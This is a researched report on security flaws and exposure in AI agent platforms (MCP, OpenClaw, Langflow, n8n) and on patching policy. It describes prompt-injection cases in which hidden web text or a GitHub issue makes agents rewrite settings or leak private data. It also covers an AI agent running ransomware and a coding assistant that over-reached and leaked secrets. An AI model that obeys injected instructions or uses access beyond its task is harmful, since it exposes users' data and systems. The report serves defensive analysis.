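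Anthropic disagreed that this was a flaw. After OX contacted the company on January 7, Anthropic replied that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who promotes his own security tool. Most of what is public about Anthropic's position comes through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic explicitly put on the record was "expected", and that the company did not respond to a request for comment.

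According to the MCP project's security policy, a local server often has similar privileges to the client that starts it. A malicious server can already run code because the user chose to run it, and the kit can't protect the user from it. The policy describes the stdio transport as "not a sandbox" and makes anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them.

That reasoning works well for a user who installs a malicious server. It is less convincing when a stranger enters a command on a platform's web page, because the platform's owner never chose to run that program. LangChain, whose software also passes commands to Anthropic's kit, addressed this case more directly by telling OX that the application's author has to check input from untrusted sources. This position is reasonable, since programming languages generally have a function for starting other programs,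 and a developer who lets strangers control it has made a mistake in the application.

Some maintainers declined to make changes because they already had other safeguards. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that several coding tools ask the user before changing their MCP settings, and that other products run the commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

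User approval has limits too. OX found that some coding tools asked for approval even when the user did not know what the change contained. Under a stricter rule in the Model Context Protocol, applications that offer one-click installation of local servers must show the complete command and get consent before running it. This protects someone at their own computer if they understand the command, but it doesn't help a platform whose web page accepts commands from an attacker.

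Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, saw merit in both positions. VentureBeat quotes him as saying the research exposed "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". In *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), he is more cautious about OX's framing, and Muncaster reports the view that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input. Curran also warns that leaving the kits unchanged means fixing the problem at thousands of separate points, so mistakes will persist for years.

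Anthropic has the better argument about where the mistake lies, but OX has the better argument about how to fix it. Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that if every project fixed its own input checks, repairs would take weeks, and some would fail or never come. A change to the kits would still have to reach users, but fewer developers would need to find and understand the problem themselves.

According to CSO Online, OX also wanted the kits to block high-risk programs by default. Flowise's experience suggests, however, that attackers could get around such a block by misusing a program that the kits still allowed. Letting users choose only from complete commands prepared in advance would be much safer, but somewhat less flexible.

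Anthropic no longer makes this decision alone. It gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, the month before OX contacted Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. The only apparent action by Anthropic that SecurityWeek reports is new guidance to use MCP adapters "with caution". According to Model Context Protocol, the MCP project's security group lists the isolation of local server processes among the topics it shares with the transports group.

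### The affected products by August

OX Security published the status of ten products in April. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, as it stood in August 2026, lists the affected versions.

| Product | OX Security's status in April | OX Security's advisory in August |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Patched | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | Patched | Hosted service patched; downloadable version 0.15.0 affected |
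| Bisheng | Patched | All versions affected; entry awaiting an update |
| Upsonic | Warning added | All versions affected; warning from version 0.72.0 |
| GPT Researcher | Reported | Affected up to 3.4.4, listed as the latest version |
| Fay | Reported | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Agent Zero, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat, Windsurf | Reported | All versions affected |

Of these ten, only LiteLLM has a clearly stated fixed version that users can install. Some of the other entries may be out of date. For example, Bisheng's two entries contradict each other, and a version listed as the latest may no longer be the latest. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether a product was still vulnerable in August, and the product's users would have to check with the project. LangFlow was not in the April table, but the advisory lists all its versions as affected.

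The flaw in Windsurf, a coding tool, is more worrying because an attacker could exploit it without the user's approval. OX found that hidden text on a web page could make the agent change its own MCP settings, and Windsurf would then run the attacker's command. Other coding tools asked the user to approve the change. In May, Bustan told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team had not responded to the report and that the flaw was still unpatched. Removing the agent's permission to edit those settings would block this attack even without a patch to MCP.

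Hosted services were easier to patch. DocsGPT and Letta, another agent platform, fixed their own websites, but the advisory still lists their downloadable software as affected.

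## What scans of live agent systems found

Internet scans show part of what happens after a maintainer releases a fix, because they examine the copies people are running, including those whose owners never installed the fix.

### What a scan can observe

Scanning companies such as Censys contact addresses across the public internet and store the replies. Researchers search those replies for signs of a particular program, such as a page title or an icon. Each match is only a candidate, so they contact the address to check that the program responds as expected. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

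A reply from a server shows that outsiders can reach it. The reply may include a version number, which researchers can compare with lists of known flaws, and it often shows whether the server requires a login. To learn more, researchers have to call the server's tools with harmless test input and watch what happens. That takes more care because the servers belong to other people.

Scans can't see local MCP servers or systems behind a company firewall. Padilla thinks that local servers may be the majority.

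### Tests of 414 MCP servers

Padilla ran four scans in July 2026, three days apart, using eleven sources that included software registries and scanning companies' databases. The four scans together confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found the 68 reported flaws.

One published flaw was in a server that searches a collection of documents. The server put the user's search text into a database query without checking it. Padilla confirmed the flaw from the size of the reply and kept no documents. Another server would fetch any web address it received, apparently including the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. That request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, which suggests that the server tried to connect but doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained a credential. Both servers have since received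 fixes.

The automated tests flagged many more problems than the 68 that Padilla verified by hand. For example, they flagged 38 servers for command injection and 47 for tool descriptions that could mislead a model. Padilla advises treating these counts as estimates because nobody has yet measured how often the tests are wrong.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. An attacker who can call such a tool doesn't need a software flaw to run commands. However, Padilla identified the tools largely from their names, descriptions and inputs, and some may run in a sandbox that limits the damage.

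### Why so many servers disappeared

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone on July 24. In the paper's abstract, Padilla interprets this as a sign of "rapid deployment cycles without security review", but the paper had no information about which servers had undergone security review.

The paper also offers more ordinary explanations for the turnover. Hosting platforms create temporary previews of new code, automated tests start servers and shut them down, and developers' laptops go offline. A team with a strict security review could have the same turnover if it used temporary previews.

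Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, which supports the idea that many servers are short-lived trials. Padilla's scans may also have missed some servers that were still running. Between the second and third scans, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of candidates grew by only 13%. Because the results varied so much, a server's absence from the next scan is weak evidence that its owner shut it down.

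The most dangerous servers tended to stay online longer. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical in the third scan, nine (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that people were using the critical servers for work close to production. The group is small, but the difference gives some reason to doubt that the worst exposures were all brief experiments.

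### What missing OAuth means

Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them checked an API key or another fixed token. In the third scan, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

The way Padilla chose servers for testing probably raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error. MCP's OAuth rules require that response, so many servers with OAuth would never have entered the sample.

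Zhou and colleagues' larger survey included servers that required a login:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

About 70% of these servers lacked OAuth, which is probably closer to the true rate for public MCP servers. But 41% had no authentication at all, compared with 23% in Padilla's third scan. The two studies may have used different criteria. Padilla counted servers that required no credential when someone called a tool, while Zhou and colleagues' automated check relied on the opening exchange with each server. A server can answer that exchange for anyone and still require a credential later. The studies also found their servers through different sources.

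A missing login is harmful only if the server's tools reach something that needs protection, and an automated count of servers without logins doesn't make that distinction. A server that searches public documentation can reasonably be open to everyone, like the website it searches. But Zhou and colleagues also found an MCP server without authentication that was connected to a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

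Servers that use OAuth can also be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common type of flaw, which affected 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new applications register with the login system automatically.

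These 119 servers are not a random sample. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, since they couldn't automate tests of the others. They then excluded 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which may have been among the best protected, and 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one service. In the full count of 7,973, every combination of address and port is a separate server, so that count probably includes many duplicates too.

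### Live tests compared with reading code

Other researchers have covered far more software without contacting any servers. Padilla lists studies in which Li and Gao analysed 67,057 entries in MCP registries, Sun and colleagues analysed 39,884 GitHub repositories, and Hasan and colleagues analysed 1,899.

Reading code can reveal flaws that a scan can't reach, such as those behind a login or in a local server. But reading code can't show whether anyone runs the program, which version they run, or whether they have added a login or a sandbox. Live tests can show some of this for servers that respond, but they find only flaws that outsiders can trigger.

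Both methods often find poor input checking. It caused all three flaws that Padilla describes in detail and most of the publicly reported flaws in the datasets from Shi and colleagues and from He and colleagues.

The methods' results differ much more on how common flaws are. Padilla's live tests flagged 9% of 414 servers for command injection, far below the 86% in Kumar and colleagues' code analysis, which covers every kind of weakness. Padilla's figure leaves out any command injection flaws that the tests couldn't trigger. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of MCP servers that an attacker could break into.

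### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a widely installed personal agent with public code. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw within a few days in late January 2026. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server and takes requests through chat apps. Depending on what the user connects, it can read email, edit files and run commands.

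The user manages the agent through a control panel in a web browser. Anyone else who gets into the panel may be able to use the agent's access. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels in January and could obtain credentials for the connected applications.

In a report published on February 9, the security rating company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), which compares the report with OpenClaw's code. SecurityScorecard recognised the instances mainly by their control panel icon and classed 12,812 of them as open to remote code execution. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 23,505 had an active panel.

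An exposed panel may still require a login. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which counted 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, found that most of the instances it saw required a token. But Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, tested a copy for the security company Bitsight and found that it accepted a single letter as the token. Users could also run versions from before the final renaming without authentication.

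SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default settings for much of the exposure, saying that the program accepts connections from any network unless the user restricts it. The *Analysis* disputes this, finding that the ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, while the supplied Docker configuration opens the panel to the network. Censys also describes the default as local. Cruz attributes the exposure to the many users who deliberately open the panel so they can reach their assistant from anywhere. Safer defaults would help, but some users would override them.

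### Old versions after the fix

On January 29, OpenClaw's developers released a version that fixed three serious flaws. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 78% of exposed instances still displayed an earlier name, Clawdbot or Moltbot. The *Analysis* concludes that these instances lacked the fixes. The name only roughly indicates the version, so some instances with the new name may also have been out of date.

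SecurityScorecard published its results eleven days after the fix, so they don't show how many users eventually updated. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot instances was still rising after the name changed to OpenClaw, which suggests that some owners had newly installed an old copy rather than ignored an update. The cause is unknown. If old installation guides or packages kept producing outdated copies, telling existing users to update would not solve the problem.

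The *Analysis* also reports that none of the flaws it checked was exploitable in OpenClaw's current code. That is good news for people who had updated, but the scan covered the versions people were actually running, so the two findings are compatible.

SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution. That figure can't simply be a count of old versions, because if 78% of the 40,214 instances lacked the fixes, the count would be about 31,000. The flaws also had different requirements. According to Techzine, one worked only if the user clicked a malicious link, and another was in the Mac application.

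### The "63% vulnerable" figure

News reports gave a much higher share of vulnerable instances than these counts suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) calls the same 63% "exploitable". Neither article gives the total used to calculate the percentage, and 12,812 is only 32% of 40,214.

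The result depends heavily on which instances go into the calculation:

| Instances counted as vulnerable | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12,812 open to remote code execution | 40,214 exposed instances | 31.9% |
| 12,812 open to remote code execution | 28,663 addresses | 44.7% |
| 12,812 open to remote code execution | 23,505 active panels | 54.5% |
| 14,854 in three categories combined | 23,505 active panels | 63.2% |

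The 14,854 in the last row is a sum that includes 1,493 instances that SecurityScorecard linked to known vulnerabilities and 549 that it linked to earlier breaches. This total matches the reported 63%, but that may be a coincidence. If SecurityScorecard calculated the 63% this way, it counted links to earlier breaches as vulnerabilities and may have counted some instances more than once.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives a different share of instances open to remote code execution, 35.4%. This fits the later counts of 15,200 such instances and 42,900 addresses in Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*. About a third is therefore the better-supported estimate, though it depends on how reliably SecurityScorecard identified the flaws.

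### Later counts

SecurityScorecard's total soon passed 135,000, Constantinescu (2026) reported on February 12 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to new users. Some of the growth may also have come from the scan reaching more of the internet, since SecurityScorecard found its first 40,000 instances in only 24 hours.

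CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports an OpenClaw count of 63,070, from a search of Censys data at the end of March. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) reports that Censys counted more than 54,000 control panels by July.

| Date in 2026 | Scanning company | Exposed OpenClaw instances | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Censys |
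| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | Over 30,000 in total | Cruz |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* |
| February 12 | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Sabin |

These figures don't form a single trend. Bitsight added up every distinct instance it saw over 13 days, so its total includes instances that had already gone offline and might count a user twice if they moved an instance to a new address. Scans also count any undetected decoys that security researchers set up to look like exposed agents. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of a much higher figure, more than 500,000 internet-facing instances.

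CyberDesserts treats the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 as real progress and lists patching among the likely causes, but the two numbers come from different companies. Blocking outside access to a panel removes it from the count, even if the agent keeps the same old version and permissions, while patching alone leaves a reachable panel in the count. The two Censys figures, from March and July, are a better comparison and suggest a smaller decline, although Censys may have searched differently each time.

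None of these later counts measures how many OpenClaw users had installed the January fixes. Censys did check versions of n8n, an automation program that can connect AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers in July and could read the version on 89% of them. Of the servers whose version it could read, 76%, or about 77,000, ran a version with at least one critical flaw disclosed since December 2025. That is at least 68% of all the exposed servers.

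That is stronger evidence of slow patching than OpenClaw's old names, because Censys checked version numbers against known flaws. But an affected version may not be exploitable if the owner has turned off the vulnerable feature or restricted who can use it.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity, and SiliconANGLE took this to mean that attackers had already compromised some of them. But OpenClaw had been popular for only about two weeks, so some of the breaches may have happened before anyone installed it at those addresses. A scan can't show whether attackers got in through OpenClaw, so investigators would need records from the machines or of the attackers' activity.

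## Attacks on unpatched agent platforms

Security companies study attackers by running decoy servers, deliberately vulnerable machines that record every attempt to break in. In 2026, the security company Sysdig published three reports on attacks against Langflow, the IBM-owned workflow tool whose maintainers were slow to answer OX Security.

Langflow users build an agent on screen by arranging components such as a model, a document search and a database. The server that runs the agent needs a credential for each outside service. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), Langflow servers hold keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, for Amazon's cloud and for databases. Anyone who takes over the server can use those services, even if the services themselves have no flaws.

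Langflow components can also contain Python code, so the server runs users' code as part of normal operation. If it doesn't check who supplied the code, an outsider can run programs on the server.

### The flaw of March 2026

The owner of a Langflow workflow can let visitors run it without logging in. In the versions affected by CVE-2026-33017, the server also ran, without a sandbox, code that visitors supplied. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of the feature. The project's advisory, *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (GitHub, 2026), therefore recommended that the server run only the workflow its owner had saved.

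| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| March 17, 20:05 | The project publishes its advisory | |
| March 18, 16:04 | Sysdig's decoys record the first attempt | 20 hours |
| March 18, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying secrets from a decoy | 25 hours |
| March 20, 05:16 | The National Vulnerability Database publishes its entry | 57 hours |
| March 25 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 8 days |
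| April 8 | Deadline for federal agencies to fix it | 22 days |

Sysdig and the advisory give the same time of disclosure, to the minute. The last two dates come from Thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026), which reproduces CISA's record. A company that relied on the National Vulnerability Database would have learned of the flaw 37 hours after the first recorded attempt to exploit it, and one that waited for the KEV catalogue would have been delayed by a week.

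It isn't clear that users could have installed a fix in the first 20 hours. The advisory links to a code change, but it lists version 1.8.2 as affected, and the National Vulnerability Database describes every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. Two days after disclosure, Sysdig was still advising users to turn off public sharing or restrict access to the server if no patched version was available.

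OSV's *CVE-2026-48519*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes another critical remote code execution flaw in the same sharing feature. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.9.2, so an owner who promptly installed 1.9.0 and then stopped checking for updates would still have had a vulnerable server.

### What the decoys recorded

Sysdig recorded attempts from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four of the addresses sent identical test requests, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind them. The other two looked for passwords and keys and sent what they found to the same machine, so they may also have shared an operator, which would mean there were only two attackers in total.

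Sysdig stresses that no public exploit code existed when the attempts began and that the attackers worked from the advisory alone. But the advisory contains a complete demonstration of the attack, at least in the version last updated on March 26. If the demonstration was there from the start, the attackers had less work to do than Sysdig suggests.

Attacks may also have begun less than 20 hours after disclosure. Sysdig set up its decoys within hours of the advisory, so it would have missed any earlier attacks, and attackers may have reached other servers before the decoys.

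The decoys provide much less evidence of damage. Sysdig's title refers to compromised AI pipelines, but the attacks described were all on Sysdig's own machines, so the company can't tell from them how many real servers attackers broke into. Careful attackers may also be missing from the record. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Honeypot?* warns that attackers often detect decoys and manipulate them to mislead researchers. Decoys are still a standard research tool, and Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen used them in *Decoy Databases* to study attacks on exposed databases.

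Sysdig also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells software that watches running programs for suspicious behaviour, and it argues that such monitoring becomes the main defence when there are only hours to patch. However, it published the times and source addresses of the attempts, so other companies can compare them with their own records.

### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Ransomware attackers make data unusable and demand payment to restore it. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for whoever operated the agent.

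The agent got into a Langflow server through an older flaw, CVE-2025-3248. It then attacked a separate server that ran a database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other services. It encrypted 1,342 settings and deleted whole databases. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't recover the settings even by paying.

None of the weaknesses was new. Most of the safeguards below come from Clark's recommendations.

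| Weak point | Safeguard that would have blocked that step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow ran code from people who had not logged in | The update that fixed the flaw in March 2025 | Patch |
| The Langflow program could read keys to other services | Keys in a separate secrets manager, out of the program's reach | Permission |
| An internal file store accepted its default password | A new password | Permission |
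| The database's administrator account was open to the internet | Connections from approved machines only | Permission |
| Nacos had a login flaw known since 2021 | An updated version, kept off the internet | Patch |

AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-3248)* lists version 1.3.0 as the fix for the Langflow flaw but also as an affected version. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in May 2025. The fix had been available for 15 months when Sysdig published its report on July 1, 2026.

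The database account was probably the most important weakness. The agent logged in with the administrator's password, and Sysdig does not know where the password came from. Since the database was reachable from the internet, an attacker who already had the password might not have needed Langflow at all. Updating Langflow would have closed the route Sysdig observed, but it is unclear whether that would have saved the data. Updating Nacos would not have been enough, because anyone who controlled the database could still create a Nacos administrator.

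One safeguard, a custom signing key, may have worked. Nacos comes with a default key that has been public since 2020 and lets attackers forge logins. Clark lists a forged login among the agent's methods, but later writes that the agent abandoned this approach because the server used a custom key.

The Langflow server itself may have been a decoy. Clark mentions "planted" text that the agent read and a file captured inside a "jail", a sealed-off environment. However, SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* describes the server as belonging to an organisation. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same server later in July and got in through the same flaw, which a real owner would probably have fixed by then. If the server was a decoy, Sysdig chose which keys and passwords the agent would find there. The case would then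 show what attackers look for, but it would be poor evidence of what real owners leave within reach.

Clark describes the database server as a real victim's production system. Sysdig's account of that part of the attack comes from material it captured on the Langflow server. According to the agent's code, the agent had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

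Sysdig has fairly good evidence that a language model carried out the attack. The code contained explanations of each step, and the agent diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who points out that a person still directed the agent. Walton thinks that person was unskilled, since a ransom is hard to collect without the key to the data. Together, the two accounts suggest that an attacker now needs less skill to do this much damage.

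### Why the surrounding systems went unpatched

*JADEPUFFER*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes the attack to familiar weaknesses, including unpatched flaws and excessive privileges. These explain how the attack succeeded, but not why the owners had left the weaknesses in place. Sysdig's reports suggest several reasons, some better supported than others.

Unsafe defaults are the best-documented problem. Exploiting the March flaw required a publicly shared workflow, but Langflow's automatic login, on by default, let an outsider get around that requirement. According to Clark, many Nacos owners never change its default signing key. An owner who installs every update can still be exposed if they leave an unsafe default in place.

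Credentials accumulate on these servers, even when operators are careful, because Langflow workflows need them. It is less certain how powerful the keys usually are, since Sysdig describes keys to cloud accounts and databases as typical but doesn't report a count.

The evidence about fast adoption is indirect. Sysdig infers that many servers are exposed from Langflow's more than 145,000 GitHub stars, but a person can star a project without running it. Clark adds that people often set up Langflow servers quickly and without network controls, but gives no figures.

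Unclear ownership and missing inventories are also inferences. Sysdig says that data science teams run many of these servers and may not patch them as regularly as a company's main systems, and that companies often deploy such tools outside their normal security reviews. This is plausible, since a data scientist may set up a trial server and move on to other work without the security team knowing that the server exists. But Sysdig doesn't measure how often this happens in any of its three reports.

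Some owners may know about an update but skip it because it could break their workflows. Version counts, such as Censys's count of n8n servers, don't show why a server wasn't updated.

### How AI affects the time available to patch

Attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities faster before the newest AI models arrived. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. According to its data, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches.

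Part of that fall may come from the method. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, its recent figures leave out flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now, while the 2018 figure can include flaws first exploited years after disclosure. The medians also cover only exploited flaws, so they don't mean that every new flaw comes under attack within hours.

Sysdig also reports that by 2023, 80% of public exploits appeared before the official advisory. Faster patching can't prevent attacks that start before a fix exists, but limits on what the server can reach still help.

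The most widely noticed jump in AI hacking ability came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated multi-step attacks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models.

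Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. A June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the number of new CVEs jumped under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos, but so did spending on the search.

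A model that is good at finding flaws can help attackers before anyone has disclosed the problem, or help maintainers fix it first. Skill at writing exploits lets a model turn a published advisory into a working attack, which leaves users less time to install the fix. The evidence of improvement is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws, and exploit writing puts more pressure on users.

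A seven-month lead in April would have disappeared by about November if other models had kept to the trend. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

There is less evidence on how much attackers are using these abilities. Sysdig attributed the March attempts on Langflow to a scanning tool and custom scripts, and did not report any use of AI. In the JadePuffer case, an agent worked very quickly once it was inside, but the flaws were old and the owners had had plenty of time to patch them. The agent mainly made it easier to exploit their delay. Clark expects agents to try every known old flaw at almost no cost. If so, owners of obscure, outdated servers can no longer assume that attackers won't bother with them.

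AI can also increase the number of patches needed. CISA linked its June directive partly to AI's effect on the number of newly identified flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An organisation with more patches to install and less time for each has to decide which can wait.

### CISA's Directive 26-04

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (*BOD 26-04*), which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, bases that decision on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or only partial control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, but each agency has to answer the first for each of its own systems.

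CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into eight rows:

| What is true of the flaw and the system | Not in the KEV catalogue | In the KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable and total control | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed and total control | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
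| Automatable and total control | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 14 days |
| Total control only | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| None of these | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

The March 2026 Langflow flaw was easy to exploit automatically and gave attackers control of the server. For an exposed server, the newer schedule would have allowed three days to patch, even before the KEV listing. The earlier rules gave agencies 14 days after the listing. The first exploitation attempts came 20 hours after the advisory, so even three days from disclosure would have been too long for some owners.

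An agency could have extended its deadline from three days to 60 by taking the Langflow server off the public internet before the KEV listing. After the listing, the deadline would have been three days whether or not the server was public.

CISA has since added more Langflow flaws to the catalogue. In July, *U.S. CISA adds Adobe ColdFusion, Joomlack Page Builder, Langflow* (Paganini, 2026) reported the addition of CVE-2026-55255. The directive's schedule allowed either 3 or 14 days to fix a flaw in the catalogue. An agency with an exposed server had 3 days if attackers could automate the attack or gain total control, and 14 days otherwise. Agencies had until December 7 to adopt the schedule, so some may not have been following it in July. In August, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reported another Langflow flaw, with a severity score of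 9.8 out of 10. That made at least four exploited Langflow flaws in 15 months.

The directive binds federal civilian agencies but exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same December date. CISA encourages everyone else to follow the schedule.

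The schedule also depends on CVE numbers. If a flaw appears only in a project's issue list, without a CVE number, CISA publishes no answers about it, and an agency has to judge the risk itself.

### Fast patching and broken systems

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. Some systems are hard to patch, and the directive's guidance tells agencies to contact CISA if they have severe difficulty.

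An update can break an agent platform because the platform connects to so many other programs. Even a correct fix can remove a feature people use. For example, the fix recommended for the March flaw stopped visitors from supplying their own version of a shared workflow, so any application that relied on this would have stopped working. Testing would reveal the problem, but it takes time.

Whether to take an unpatched server offline while testing the update depends on what the server can reach. If an exposed Langflow server holds keys to a company's cloud account, disconnecting it for a day will usually do much less harm than losing the keys. If a platform is available only inside the company and holds a few narrow credentials, the owner can reasonably risk leaving it running for a few days while testing the update.

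Patching too quickly can also destroy evidence. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance tells agencies to collect evidence before they patch, including data in memory that disappears when the machine shuts down. According to Inside Privacy, agencies should do both within 24 hours of the KEV listing and report any intrusion within 72 hours. A patch also doesn't remove an attacker who is already in the system or cancel stolen keys. Sysdig advised owners of exposed Langflow servers to replace their keys and passwords as a precaution.

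Wiley Rein also objects in its alert that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. This is only partly right, because the schedule gives three days for an unlisted flaw that meets the other three criteria. The firm's objection about flaws with no patch is stronger, because until a fix exists, the owner of an affected server can only disconnect it, turn off the vulnerable feature or reduce what the server can reach.

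## Incidents caused by access that agents should not have had

The JadePuffer agent got in through old flaws that the owners could have patched. In other incidents, most of the software worked as intended, but an agent caused harm because it had access its task didn't require.

### Private data in a public pull request

In May 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use a public GitHub issue to steal data from private repositories. They set up a user with a public repository, some private ones and an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server, then asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues. One issue contained hostile instructions. The agent followed them, copying details from the private repositories, including the user's salary, into a pull request on the public one.

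This was a demonstration, so no real user lost anything. But the agent ran on Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models at the time, and GitHub's server had no bug to patch, since it received a valid token and did what the token allowed.

The agent's token should have been restricted to the one public repository. A read-only token with the same broad access would have prevented the pull request, but the agent would still have read the private data. The application asked for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to always allow calls.

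### Coding agents that exposed secrets

An agent can also leak secrets when nobody is attacking it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. Such files contain a program's settings, often including the passwords it uses. The assistant collected all the variables on the machine, which can also include secrets, and repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. It leaked live production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system.

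The damage from such a leak depends on where the secrets go. If a password appears only in the assistant's conversation, it may reach the model's provider and any saved logs. If the assistant publishes it, anyone can use it. The owner should replace the password in both cases.

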